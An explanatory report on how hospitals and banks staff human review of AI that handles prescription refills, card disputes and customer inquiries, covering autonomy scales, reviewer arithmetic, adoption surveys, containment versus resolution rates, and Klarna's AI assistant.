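# Human oversight of AI in healthcare and finance, and how it is staffed as AI answers customer inquiries

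## What human reviewers do in hospitals and banks that use AI

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does, judging whether the result is right, and stepping in when it is not. Hospitals, health insurers, banks and payment firms use AI to answer questions from patients and customers, and to prepare or, in some cases, make decisions about them. They generally keep staff to approve, audit or take over part of the work. A reviewer is anyone whose job is to check AI output, which can include radiologists and call-centre agents.

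*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns named people to monitor a system and intervene. Their work succeeds if it makes harm rarer or milder. A nurse who happens to notice a wrong dose while passing a screen does something useful, but this is not oversight in that sense, because a hospital cannot rely on it when planning a service.

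### A refill and a disputed charge

Suppose a patient phones her clinic to renew her blood-pressure tablets and an AI voice agent answers. Retell AI (2026), which sells such agents, describes the agent taking her name, date of birth, callback number, medicine and pharmacy, then reading the request back to her. If she asks a clinical question, such as whether she can take the tablets with a new painkiller, the agent transfers the call to a pharmacist, along with a private message. Otherwise it logs the request as routine and adds it to a staff worklist. The prescription has not yet been renewed. *How an AI agent handles prescription refill requests, and where it stops* (Demirsar, 2026), written for the vendor Hello Patient, also describes the agent stopping at this point and handing a complete request to the person who approves it.

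When a bank customer calls about a card payment he does not recognise, an AI agent can confirm his identity, go through the transactions with him, collect the facts for the claim, file it and give him a claim number, according to Replicant's *Can AI Agents Handle Credit Card Dispute and Fraud Claim Calls?* (2026). Replicant, which sells this agent, advises against letting it decide the outcome. Other software may prepare the file before a person opens it. Microsoft describes a dispute agent that pulls transaction records and fraud logs, applies the bank's rules to check eligibility, and flags disputes that look ineligible or abusive. American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard accelerate AI tools for businesses* reports that a service from Visa and the software company ServiceNow analyses the customer's history for the bank's human agent but does not resolve the dispute. The human agent then decides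 who bears the loss.

These are mostly vendors' accounts of how a product should work, and customers' experience is more mixed. The consumer-research firm JD Power ran four studies of US banking and card services in 2026. CXM World's *US Bank App AI Assistants Handle Simple Jobs but Leave Customers Stuck* (2026) summarises their finding that the assistants in banks' apps handle routine requests but fail when someone tries to report fraud or dispute a charge. A customer who cannot get past the assistant gets little help from an investigator, even one with full power to decide the dispute. JD Power (2026) urged banks to build in a smooth handover to staff.

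### Before, during or after

Four terms describe how the person and the AI share a case.

- **Human in the loop**: a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect.
- **Human on the loop**: the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in.
- **Retrospective review**: people check AI decisions after those decisions have taken effect, either all of them or a sample.
- **Escalation**: a case passes from the AI to a person, because the AI, the customer or a rule prompts it.

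The refill and the dispute both have a human in the loop for the decision that matters, and the call to the pharmacist is an escalation. Card-fraud screening usually works differently because a bank cannot have someone approve every payment while the shopper waits at the till. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) accordingly places fraud detection on the loop and clinical decision support in the loop. However, its definition of "in the loop" is broader than the one above, since it includes real-time feedback and checks triggered only by certain risk indicators. Two hospitals could therefore both advertise a human in the loop when staff at one approve every output and staff at the other approve only a selection.

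A single service can move through several of these arrangements. In a Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the pilot is designed to have physicians check requests before renewals go out, then check them afterwards, and finally see only the cases that the system's rules send to a clinician.

The timing of human review matters because some errors cannot be undone. A bank can later pay a refund it wrongly refused, but a hospital cannot take back the wrong drug once a patient has taken it. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, argues that human oversight should come before irreversible or high-consequence actions rather than be added as a nominal last step.

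### How far the AI may go

"In the loop" and "on the loop" are coarse categories. Liu and Liu (2026) propose a finer scale with five levels, A0 to A4, in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November. The table's examples are illustrative, and its bank column extends the clinical scale to banking by analogy.

| Level | Name | Refill | Card dispute |
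|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | AI shows the medication list and the date of the last visit | AI shows the transaction record |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | AI suggests renewing; a clinician writes the order | AI suggests that the claim is eligible; an investigator decides and enters the outcome |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | AI prepares the order; a clinician approves it before release | AI prepares the refund; an investigator approves it |
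| A3 | Bounded delegated action | AI renews medicines on a fixed list, with no approval of the single case | AI refunds claims below a set amount |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | AI manages the treatment over time and adjusts it | AI changes its handling of claims as fraud patterns change |

The most important boundaries are those between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the AI starts to prepare something that a system could execute, and Liu and Liu require a person to give explicit, informed authorisation for each case before release. From A3 onward, this requirement no longer applies, and there is a human on the loop at most.

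The level applies to a particular action within a task, not to the whole product. The refill agent logs requests without asking anybody, but it only supplies information for the renewal itself (A0). It would reach A2 if it also drafted the order. The dispute agent files the claim unaided, but Microsoft's eligibility check is at A1 because an investigator still has to decide. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, offers a general scale that suits a bank better: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously within bounds. It also classifies each action separately, and it cautions that a recommendation can have serious effects even if the AI executes nothing. This applies to the dispute, because an investigator who opens a file already marked "ineligible" does not start from a neutral position.

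Liu and Liu accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level, so they do not recommend that everyone move up the scale. They have not shown that two people would assign the same system to the same level, and they leave that question to independent evaluation.

### Where the person stays, and who it is

Practice differs between countries and institutions, but organisations tend to keep people at the same points.

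| Decision | What the AI usually contributes | Who reviews | What the reviewer settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Marks suspect areas on a scan, gives a probability | Physician, often a radiologist | The finding in the report |
| Orders for drugs and tests | Drafts the order | Physician, nurse or pharmacist, within their licence | Whether the order goes out |
| Coverage denials | Compares the request with the insurer's criteria | Nurse first, physician for the denial | Whether the patient needs the treatment |
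| Credit refusals | Scores the applicant | Underwriter | Borderline and contested applications |
| Fraud and money-laundering alerts | Blocks or ranks transactions | Investigator | Whether to release the payment or report the customer |
| Complaints | Summarises the case, drafts a reply | Service agent | The remedy |

Human review is stricter in some uses than in others. Lenders refuse many applications automatically, and an underwriter sees the file only if it is close to the approval threshold or the applicant objects (European law covers this extensively). Diagnosis traditionally has a strict rule. A health-system executive told Deloitte that a radiologist must still validate an image even when the AI classifies it as normal.

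The person listed in the table is often one of several reviewers. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist or emergency clinician reads the scan with the AI's flags and decides what to do. A senior radiologist audits those decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that can occur after a system goes into use. The first reviewer can act in time to save the current patient, while the other two mostly protect later patients.

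Hospital executives describe fairly similar limits on AI. Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer of UCHealth in Colorado, told Becker's in *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026) that AI there does not diagnose, order or treat on its own. It may prepare an order, but a clinician has to click "accept", which closely matches A2. Zane said the limit is set by "regulation, liability, and culture, not by what the models can already do". Yale New Haven Health requires a human in the loop for every clinical decision and diagnostic tool. It lets administrative models run alone, with periodic audits, once they have passed extensive human validation and beaten set benchmarks. Hoag, a two-hospital system in California, had deployed no AI agents when Becker's asked. Its chief digital officer, Kathy Azeez-Narain, doubted that anyone had the oversight systems needed for full deployment.

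So the stated boundary runs between clinical and administrative work, but it may not hold up well in use. A call about a refill becomes clinical if the patient mentions that the tablets make her dizzy. Some products already cross the boundary. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a chapter written for leaders of academic medical centres, describes inbox tools that in some configurations send replies to patients, and agents that submit insurance authorisation requests without being prompted by a person.

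The executives also do not present the line as permanent. In Qventus' *Beyond the Pilot* (2026), a software vendor's report, Deepti Pandita, chief AI officer at UCI Health, says that governance there still has a human in the loop but that tomorrow's may not. Health systems were still cautious as of October. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described them as "deeply concerned" about agents in high-risk uses, according to Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*. Survey evidence also suggests caution, but it is thin. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (2025) reports that 75% of respondents rely on human validation, but every published figure in the survey is a multiple of 12.5%, as would be expected with only eight respondents.

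### What a reviewer needs

A well-placed reviewer can still miss problems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which a tired reviewer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. In practice, a department needs competent reviewers who have enough time and information and the authority to overrule the AI.

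A reviewer may have some of the competence, information and authority that oversight requires but lack the rest. In the refill example, a pharmacist who sees only the AI's request form can confirm that the form is complete. To judge whether the patient should keep taking the drug, the pharmacist also needs her kidney results, a list of her other prescriptions, and a minute to read them. A clerk with the same information would lack the competence to judge. At the bank, an investigator may have the competence and the records but lack authority if the software blocks refunds on claims that the AI has marked ineligible, or if a manager asks for an explanation whenever the investigator overrules the AI but never when the investigator agrees with it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight produces an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they have no real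 means of preventing.

Even a well-equipped reviewer is prone to **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A pharmacist shows this bias by approving a drug because the AI found no problem, even though the patient's record contains a recent allergy note. If nobody had recorded the allergy, approving the drug would be a different kind of error, which more vigilance would not have prevented. The bias can also lead to inaction, as when a radiologist passes over a visible shadow because the AI did not flag it.

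Reviewers may not have time to check all of an AI's work from scratch. Faas and colleagues gave participants in four workshops 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded exam answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to go through every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and recorded how people experienced the task, so they don't show which approach catches more errors.

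### How many reviewers

The time available for each case is largely a staffing decision, and the arithmetic is simple:

reviewers = cases × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ working minutes per reviewer

If a service's AI handles 6,000 cases a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take 12,000 minutes a day. A reviewer has 360 working minutes a day after breaks and meetings, so the service needs 34 reviewers on duty each day (12,000 ÷ 360 = 33.3). If the service runs all year and each reviewer works 220 days, it must employ about 57.

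The saving from AI can be modest under these conditions. If staff needed three minutes to handle each case without AI, the same volume would take 50 people a day, compared with 34 under full review.

An organisation can quickly reduce the number of reviewers further in two ways. It can review a 10% sample, which takes 1,200 minutes, or four reviewers. Or it can keep reviewing 100% of cases but cut each review from two minutes to 12 seconds, which takes the same total time. The staffing cost is the same, but only the second option lets the organisation keep saying that a person checks every case.

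If the AI gets 1% of cases wrong, or 60 a day, a random tenth will contain about six of those errors, and no one will review the other 54. Reviewers who spend 12 seconds on every case will see all 60, and they need to catch only one in ten to match careful reviewers who catch every error in the sample. Quick review therefore seems better for catching errors, but a careful sample also measures how often the system makes them. Five days of sampling produce 3,000 proper reviews, enough to estimate a 1% error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. Quick review counts only the errors people caught, with no way of knowing how many they missed.

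The sample can also be chosen by risk rather than at random. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes triggers for closer review of a task, including the severity of possible harm, irreversibility and uncertainty. A tenth chosen this way should contain more of the dangerous errors than a random tenth, provided that the selection method doesn't miss the same errors as the AI. Reviewing a small random sample as well would test whether it does.

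The organisation that uses the AI still mostly decides what share of the AI's work to review and how long a review must last to count as one. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should scale with an AI's autonomy or what level of review remains meaningful.

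## How many inquiries AI resolves, and what the adoption surveys measure

How many agents and reviewers a service needs depends on how many inquiries AI resolves without them. None of the large surveys of hospitals and banks measures this. In those surveys, executives report what they believe AI can do, what they expect it to save, or whether their organisation uses it. Most figures on resolved inquiries come from companies that sell the software, and a few come from banks describing their own assistants.

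### What health systems expect AI to save

Four recent surveys of US health executives are relevant to cost. The American Hospital Association's *How Do Health Executives View AI?* summarises one by the consultancy Sage Growth Partners. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* covers another, by the market-research firm Eliciting Insights. The consultancies McKinsey and Deloitte ran the other two. All four firms sell research or advice and relied on what executives told them.

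| Survey | Who answered | When | Main figure | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage Growth Partners | 101 senior executives of hospitals and health systems | Published August 2025 | 75% say AI can reduce operating costs | Belief |
| Eliciting Insights | Executives of 120 health systems | 2026 | 75% use at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025 | Use |
| McKinsey | Leaders of care organisations, insurers and health-technology firms | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 82% expect a positive return; 45% have quantified one | Expectation, then measurement |
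| Deloitte | 64 finance chiefs, half from insurers and half from health systems | 2026 | 18% of heavier users and 31% of lighter users can reliably attribute gains to AI | Ability to measure |

Even taken together, the two 75% figures do not show that three-quarters of health systems are saving money with AI. An executive whose hospital has never bought an AI product can still agree that AI can reduce costs. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals invest in AI despite doubts about readiness* words the same finding more weakly, as "could reduce". Only 13% of Sage's respondents had a clear strategy for bringing AI into clinical work.

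Sage's results also depend heavily on which answers count as agreement. Both summaries report that 12% of executives consider today's algorithms robust enough to rely on. The AHA also reports that 38% "completely or somewhat agree" with that statement and 36% disagree. The 12% are presumably those who agreed completely. A writer could cite the same survey to show that hardly any executives trust AI or that opinion is evenly split.

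Eliciting Insights asked executives how they use AI, which they can answer more factually, but most of the use they reported has little to do with inquiries. The most common application was clinical note-taking, at 68% of health systems. According to Fierce Healthcare, 25% had administrative chatbots and 36% used AI to draft replies to patients' texts. The share using AI to draft replies had grown by 80% in a year, which implies it was about 20% in 2025.

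In the survey, more than half of the health systems that could quantify their return reported at least twice what they had spent. This excludes every system that could not quantify it. If 40 of the 120 could, "more than half" might mean 21 systems. Those 40 would also not be typical, since a hospital has more reason to calculate its return on a project that seems to be going well.

Some of the 82% in McKinsey's survey who expected a positive return can't yet have had one, because only half of the respondents said their organisation had implemented generative AI. The sample also extends well beyond hospitals. Health services and technology firms had the highest rate of implementation, while fewer than half of insurers had implemented it.

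Deloitte set the strictest test. It counted an organisation's attribution as mature if it consistently measured AI's effect on revenue or costs from a defined baseline, with clear responsibility for each measure. Among "scalers", which had deployed generative AI widely, 18% passed, compared with 31% of "starters", which had not. Scalers were 44% of the sample, or about 28 organisations, so the passes would be five scalers and eleven starters.

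The gap between scalers and starters could easily be due to chance because the groups are so small, though Deloitte emphasizes the scalers' lower score. The combined result is more informative. Only about 16 of the 64, or a quarter, had a reliable way to show what AI had saved or earned them. Yet 64% of the scalers and 45% of the starters expected AI to cut costs by at least 5% a year within one to two years.

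Most of the others compared costs before and after introducing AI, at least for some projects. This is weak evidence if anything else changed at the same time. Suppose a clinic starts using an AI phone agent in the same month that it opens online booking, and calls to staff fall by 20%. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole fall would be counted as the AI's effect. Even when AI does save time, costs may not fall. If a nurse spends ten minutes less each day on messages, the clinic doesn't benefit financially unless it employs fewer nurses or sees more patients. The AI can also become more expensive as people use it more, since suppliers increasingly charge by the amount of text processed.

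*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the wider economy, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. AI agents have improved a great deal since the paper first appeared in February, so a survey today might find larger effects.

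### How many banks use AI

The best evidence on banks comes from the UK, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey the firms they regulate. They published the fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI. The earlier figure was 75% of 118 firms, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The regulators cautioned against comparing the two figures directly because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. The respondents also include insurers and investment firms, so neither figure covers only banks.

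A firm counts as a user of AI whether it has one system or several hundred. A small lender trying out a note-taking tool in one department would count the same as an international bank with 49 uses, the median for such banks in 2024. The median for all firms was nine. The distribution in 2026 is just as uneven. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that almost half of firms had ten or fewer AI systems, while ten firms accounted for 43% of all systems in the survey.

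A firm can also report using AI when its systems do nothing important. Firms rated only 7% of their systems as highly material, meaning that they could have a large effect on the business or its decisions. That share was down from 16% in 2024, although the number of such systems rose. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled, and most of the additions were not highly material.

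The technology that firms report as AI has also changed. In 2024 the most common type was gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees. It made up 32% of reported uses, while the large general-purpose models behind modern chatbots made up 17%. By 2026, generative AI made up 56% of systems. A bank that said it used AI in both years could have meant a fraud-scoring formula in 2024 and a conversational assistant in 2026.

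Survey results depend at least as much on which firms answer. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of financial and real-estate firms had adopted AI. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* reports that 99% of UK financial firms use it, according to Finastra, which sells software to them. The government plan attributes part of the gap to firm size, since large firms across the economy adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. The regulators' 86% therefore seems a fair figure for the firms that answered, but it is probably too high for the thousands of small brokers and advisers that did not.

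The questions about agents bear more directly on human oversight. Of the 105 firms that completed the regulators' full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, and most used them to support people's decisions. DIGIT reports that 46% used agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, roughly level A3 on Liu and Liu's scale, and 22% used agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 16%, or about 17 firms, used agents to communicate with customers automatically, though this would rise to 34% if all planned deployments went ahead. No more than 9% expected to let agents initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes within the coming year.

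Just 2% of firms (two out of 105) had broadly autonomous agents. The 2024 edition also gives a figure of 2% for full autonomy, but as a share of AI uses rather than firms. Comparing the two figures can't establish whether autonomy has grown, because two firms could run a handful of autonomous agents or thousands of them.

The survey's most worrying result for oversight is that only around half of firms reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, though nearly all (94%) had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards. A human on the loop cannot step in without monitoring. If 80% of the same firms have agents, then at least roughly three in ten have agents and did not report ongoing monitoring.

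KPMG's surveys of US banks are more frequent but harder to interpret. The firm has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises banks on how to divide work between agents and employees. Its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) found that 47% of banks were piloting agents and 41% were deploying them in the first quarter. PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) reports a newer figure from KPMG's June survey. The 51% probably excludes banks that had already finished their pilots, so it could fall next year either because banks had given up on agents or because they had put them into full use.

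KPMG does not state in its first-quarter slides how many banks took part, and some answers changed implausibly fast. The share of respondents naming skills gaps as a barrier to showing a return rose by 76 percentage points in one quarter, to 92%. A change in the question or the respondents is a more likely explanation than a sudden loss of skills, and it would mean that a move from 47% to 51% can't be read as a trend.

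The same slides report that 76% of banks are taking a "human-in-the-loop" approach to agents over the next six to twelve months. KPMG defines this as a person validating outputs without overseeing each action or decision. By the stricter definition, some of these banks would have a human on the loop. For instance, an agent might look up an account, choose which policy applies and write to the customer, while a person checks only the letter.

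Outside the UK and the US, fewer firms may have moved past trials. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which over half of firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage. The law firm thinks most of that 21% are probably young financial-technology companies.

Banks, too, have for years told investors how much they use AI and how many hours it saves, but few have said how much money it makes, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (2026). Bank of America, Société Générale and Commerzbank have now built AI savings into their financial plans. These savings are still expectations, but investors can check later whether the banks achieved them.

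### Contained and resolved

The share of banks that use AI tells a call-centre manager little about how many calls will still need a person. For that, companies usually quote one of two rates:

- **Containment rate**: the share of conversations begun with an AI that end without passing to a person.
- **Resolution rate**: the share of inquiries in which the customer's problem was solved, however the company establishes this.

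Containment is easy to measure because the phone or chat system records every transfer. But it includes customers who got an answer, those who misunderstood it, and those who hung up in frustration. To measure resolution, a company has to find out what happened afterwards, perhaps by asking customers or checking whether they made contact again.

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 inquiries in a month. Of these, 60,000 reach the AI and the rest go straight to staff. The AI passes 18,000 of its conversations to a person, and the other 42,000 end without staff involvement. In 8,400 of those 42,000 cases, the customer later comes back with the same problem, which leaves 33,600 in which the AI appears to have solved it.

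| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 42,000 ÷ 60,000 | 70% |
| Resolution rate, AI conversations | 33,600 ÷ 60,000 | 56% |
| Share of all inquiries resolved by AI | 33,600 ÷ 100,000 | 33.6% |

The bank could publish any of these as the share of inquiries its AI handles. The last is the most useful for staffing. Staff still take the 40,000 inquiries that never reached the AI, the 18,000 transfers and, if a person deals with the returning customers, another 8,400. That makes 66,400 conversations, a third fewer than without the AI. The saving in working hours is likely to be smaller, because the AI has taken the easier cases. Well-known claims, such as the payments firm Klarna's claim that its assistant handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats, also depend on what was counted.

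Counting returning customers only approximates how many inquiries were resolved. An inquiry looks resolved if the customer gives up or goes to a branch where nobody links the visit to the call, and it may look unresolved if the customer phones about a new problem. The result also depends on how long the bank waits, because a disputed payment that seems settled after three days may bring the customer back when the next statement arrives.

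### What vendors and customers report

The widest benchmark is a 2026 report by Glia, which sells AI to banks and credit unions. EMARKETER's *Banks find AI's sweet spot* summarises the report, which draws on data from 400 institutions. Containment ranged from 41% to 94%. Routine tasks such as balance inquiries had higher rates, while account closures and problems with transfers needed staff more often. A bank's overall rate therefore depends partly on why its customers call, and a bank that gets many balance inquiries can have a higher rate than a competitor with better software.

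EMARKETER describes the inquiries in the containment range as "resolved without human intervention", which is the confusion the example above is meant to prevent. Glia also found that customers asked for a person in fewer than 10% of interactions. If that holds even where containment was only 41%, the AI or a rule initiated most of the transfers there. This may be good design, since customers don't have to insist on a person when the AI transfers inquiries it can't handle.

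Another vendor, Posh (2026), analysed twelve months of conversations at more than 125 US banks and credit unions and reported a resolution rate of 71%. Posh does not define resolution in its press release, so the figure could be based on customers' own answers, an absence of repeat calls, or little more than containment. In the worked example, counting every contained inquiry as resolved would raise the rate from a true 56% to 70%.

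Posh also reports an "85% voice return rate" and takes it as a sign that customers repeatedly choose AI. That may be true, but the rate would also rise if customers called again because the first call failed, or if they had no choice because the AI answers the bank's main number. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing why each customer called and whether the earlier problem was still open.

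Customers are less positive. Deloitte's 2026 contact-centre survey covered 100 US bank customers and 30 bank executives. About 70% of the customers had used self-service in the past year, and only a quarter of those, fewer than 20 people, said it resolved at least half of their issues without a human agent. Self-service here includes ordinary menus and web pages as well as AI. The executives rated their banks' service more highly than the customers rated theirs.

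These answers may be compatible with the vendors' figures. Vendors count conversations, and a few simple requests make up much of the total. At Posh's clients, the ten most common reasons for contact account for 60% of volume. A customer who checks her balance ten times and then spends a week dealing with a stolen card may think of the card as her only "issue" and report that the AI did not solve her problem, even though it handled ten of her eleven contacts. This explanation fits the JD Power studies, in which banks' app assistants handled routine requests but failed on fraud and disputes.

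### Bank of America's Erica

Banks' own figures can be just as hard to interpret. Bank of America says Erica, the app assistant it launched in 2018, has had more than 3.8 billion interactions with clients, with nearly 200 million more each quarter. EMARKETER's *Bank of America’s digital prowess keeps growing* reports that 20.6 million customers used Erica almost 700 million times in 2025, or about 34 times each.

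Many of these interactions are not inquiries. PYMNTS's *Bank of America’s Virtual Assistant Reaches 2 Million Interactions Per Day* reports that about 1.2 billion of the first two billion were insights and guidance that Erica delivered to clients, for example about their subscriptions, spending or deposits. The other 800 million were answers. If the same split still applied, about 80 million of the 200 million interactions in a quarter would be answers to clients' questions, though the mix may well have changed.

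The bank's broader totals reflect customer service even less. Its press release *BofA AI and Digital Innovations Fuel 30 Billion Client Interactions* (2026) reports 30 billion interactions, but EMARKETER counts 26.6 billion digital log-ins for the same year, so most of those interactions were probably people opening the app or website.

One of Bank of America's claims sounds more like a resolution rate. Bank of America (2022) stated that more than 98% of clients "get the answers they need" using Erica, and Bank of America (2025) stated that more than 98% of users "find the information they need". But a client can find information without solving his problem. If he asks how to dispute a charge and receives the right form, he has found what he needed, but the dispute has only begun. The bank also credits Erica with a significant fall in call-centre volume, and the size of that fall would be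 a better guide to staffing than the 98% figure.

### When containment costs more than it saves

A high containment rate can accompany higher costs. McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank* describes a hypothetical bot that contains 90% of disputes. If those customers call back three days later because nobody has dealt with the underlying problem, the total cost per contact can rise.

Suppose 1,000 customers call about disputes, and a call costs $8 with a person and $1 with the AI (these prices are invented). Without AI, the bank pays $8,000. With AI and 90% containment, it pays $1,000 for the AI and $800 for the 100 calls transferred to a person, an apparent saving of $6,200. If half of the 900 contained customers call back and speak to a person, the bank pays another $3,600 and saves only $2,600. It loses money only if each of these 450 repeat calls costs more than about $13.80. They could cost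 that much, since an agent may have to work out what the AI did and correct a claim it filed wrongly. In most cases, though, the bank will probably still save money, but much less than the containment rate suggests.

McKinsey gives a real example of how banks overestimate what they can automate. One bank expected AI to take over its calls about car-loan payments, which were 3.7% of all calls. It then found that AI could handle only 20% of them without significant risk, or about 740 of every 100,000 calls to the bank. To automate the rest, the bank would first have to fix problems in its processes and data. The bank had sorted calls by topic, which doesn't always show why a customer is calling. McKinsey notes that customers who ask for their balance often go on to say that it is wrong. If an AI reads out the balance and ends the call, it has contained the inquiry without resolving the problem.

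McKinsey, which sells this kind of redesign work, recommends removing the causes of calls before automating the answers. Doing so can make an AI look worse. Suppose the AI contains 70 of every 100 calls, and 30 of those 70 are from people asking whether a deposit has arrived. If the bank starts showing pending deposits clearly in its app, those 30 people no longer need to call. The AI now contains 40 of 70 calls, so its containment rate drops from 70% to 57%, even though staff still take 30 calls.

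## Klarna's AI assistant and its human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, gave most of its customer-service chats to an AI assistant in early 2024. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. The assistant kept its share of the chats and, by Klarna's estimate, does more work now than when it launched, although commentators often say the company gave up on AI.

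### What "700 agents" means

Klarna announced on 27 February 2024 that its AI assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, had held 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. It resolved customers' problems in under two minutes, down from 11. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers were about as satisfied as they were with human agents. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents.

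Klarna had reasons to publicise that number. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was nearing profitability after steep losses, was said to be considering an initial public offering, and expected the assistant to add $40 million to its results.

The 700 is a count of **full-time equivalents**, a unit that measures work by the number of full-time employees needed to do it. It estimates how many people Klarna would have had to pay to hold the same chats, and does not mean that 700 people lost their jobs. Klarna did lay off about 700 employees in 2022, before the assistant existed, but TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* points out that the two numbers are unconnected.

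Most of the agents worked for outsourcing firms, not Klarna. Siemiatkowski wrote at the launch that these firms employed about 3,000 full-time agents on Klarna's behalf, and that in the short term the agents would serve the firms' other clients. When the AI takes over an outsourced agent's work, Klarna pays the firm less, and the firm decides whether to move the agent or let them go. Klarna's figures can't show how often each happened.

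On the assumptions used earlier for reviewers (360 working minutes a day, 220 days a year), an agent has 6,600 minutes a month. If each of the 2.3 million chats in the launch figures had taken 11 minutes of an agent's time, Klarna would have needed about 3,800 agents for them, more than its whole outsourced workforce. The estimate of 700 agents implies only about two minutes of an agent's time per chat.

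The most likely explanation is that the 11 minutes were the customer's time, not the agent's. Chat agents usually serve several people at once, and some of the 11 minutes must have been spent waiting for someone to type. So the assistant may save a customer nine minutes but Klarna only about two minutes of paid work. This would also help explain how an AI handling two-thirds of the chats could replace less than a quarter of the agents' work (700 out of 3,000). Phone calls, emails and longer chats may account for the rest of the gap.

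### From 700 to 853

In November 2025 Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). GPA reports that the agent figure had risen from 700 at the start of that year, but Klarna first published the 700 in February 2024, so the 22% increase may have taken 21 months.

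Klarna's growth could explain the entire increase in the number of agents whose work the assistant does. Customers spent 32% more through Klarna in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and more purchases generally bring more questions. If the assistant keeps handling two-thirds of a growing number of chats, it will do the work of more agents without improving.

The $60 million in savings may be a yearly figure or the total since the launch. A yearly figure would come to about $70,000 per agent, which seems high for outsourced chat work.

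The newest estimate, "more than 850" in early 2026, comes from *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a page on the investor-research site Sacra. It is probably the November figure, rounded. The company has kept growing since then, and Klarna (2026) reported over 120 million consumers and a 27% rise in revenue for the second quarter. Future figures may need more care because Klarna gave the name "Klarna AI-assistant" to a different product in November. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) describes a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds and buys products. Conversations with it would provide little information about customer service.

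Klarna's own workforce shrank over the same period. Klarna reported that headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022 and that revenue per employee had reached $1.24 million. According to Computer Weekly, the number of employees fell from about 5,500 to below 3,000 as Klarna did not replace people who left.

The 853 agents and the employees counted in this decline are mostly different people, because outsourced agents are on another company's payroll. If the AI replaces an outsourced agent, Klarna's costs fall but its headcount and revenue per employee don't change. The halving of the workforce therefore reflects a drop in engineers, marketers and other office staff more than in the people who answer customers.

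### Was it a reversal?

Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg in May 2025 that Klarna had put too much emphasis on cost when organising its customer service, and that this had lowered quality. He said customers should always be able to reach a person if they wanted one. Klarna started a small pilot in which agents work remotely and log in when they choose, an arrangement he compared to Uber.

Klarna also said it remained "AI-first", and the assistant continued to handle about two-thirds of chats. Six months later, Siemiatkowski told investors about the 853 agents and promised to keep investing in the assistant.

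Klarna's change therefore seems closer to a correction than a reversal. Klarna kept the split between AI and people and tried to improve the part done by people. It neither withdrew the AI nor gave it less to do. "Reversal" fits recruitment better, because Klarna had frozen hiring and presented the assistant as a substitute for agents, then went looking for agents. Even there, a small pilot is a modest change next to an AI that does the work of several hundred people.

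Siemiatkowski may well have been complaining about the quality of both the AI and the human agents, though his meaning is not entirely clear. Most readers took him to mean the AI's answers. But a company that buys service mainly on price can also get poor service from human agents, and he responded by changing how Klarna recruits people, without reducing the AI's share of the work.

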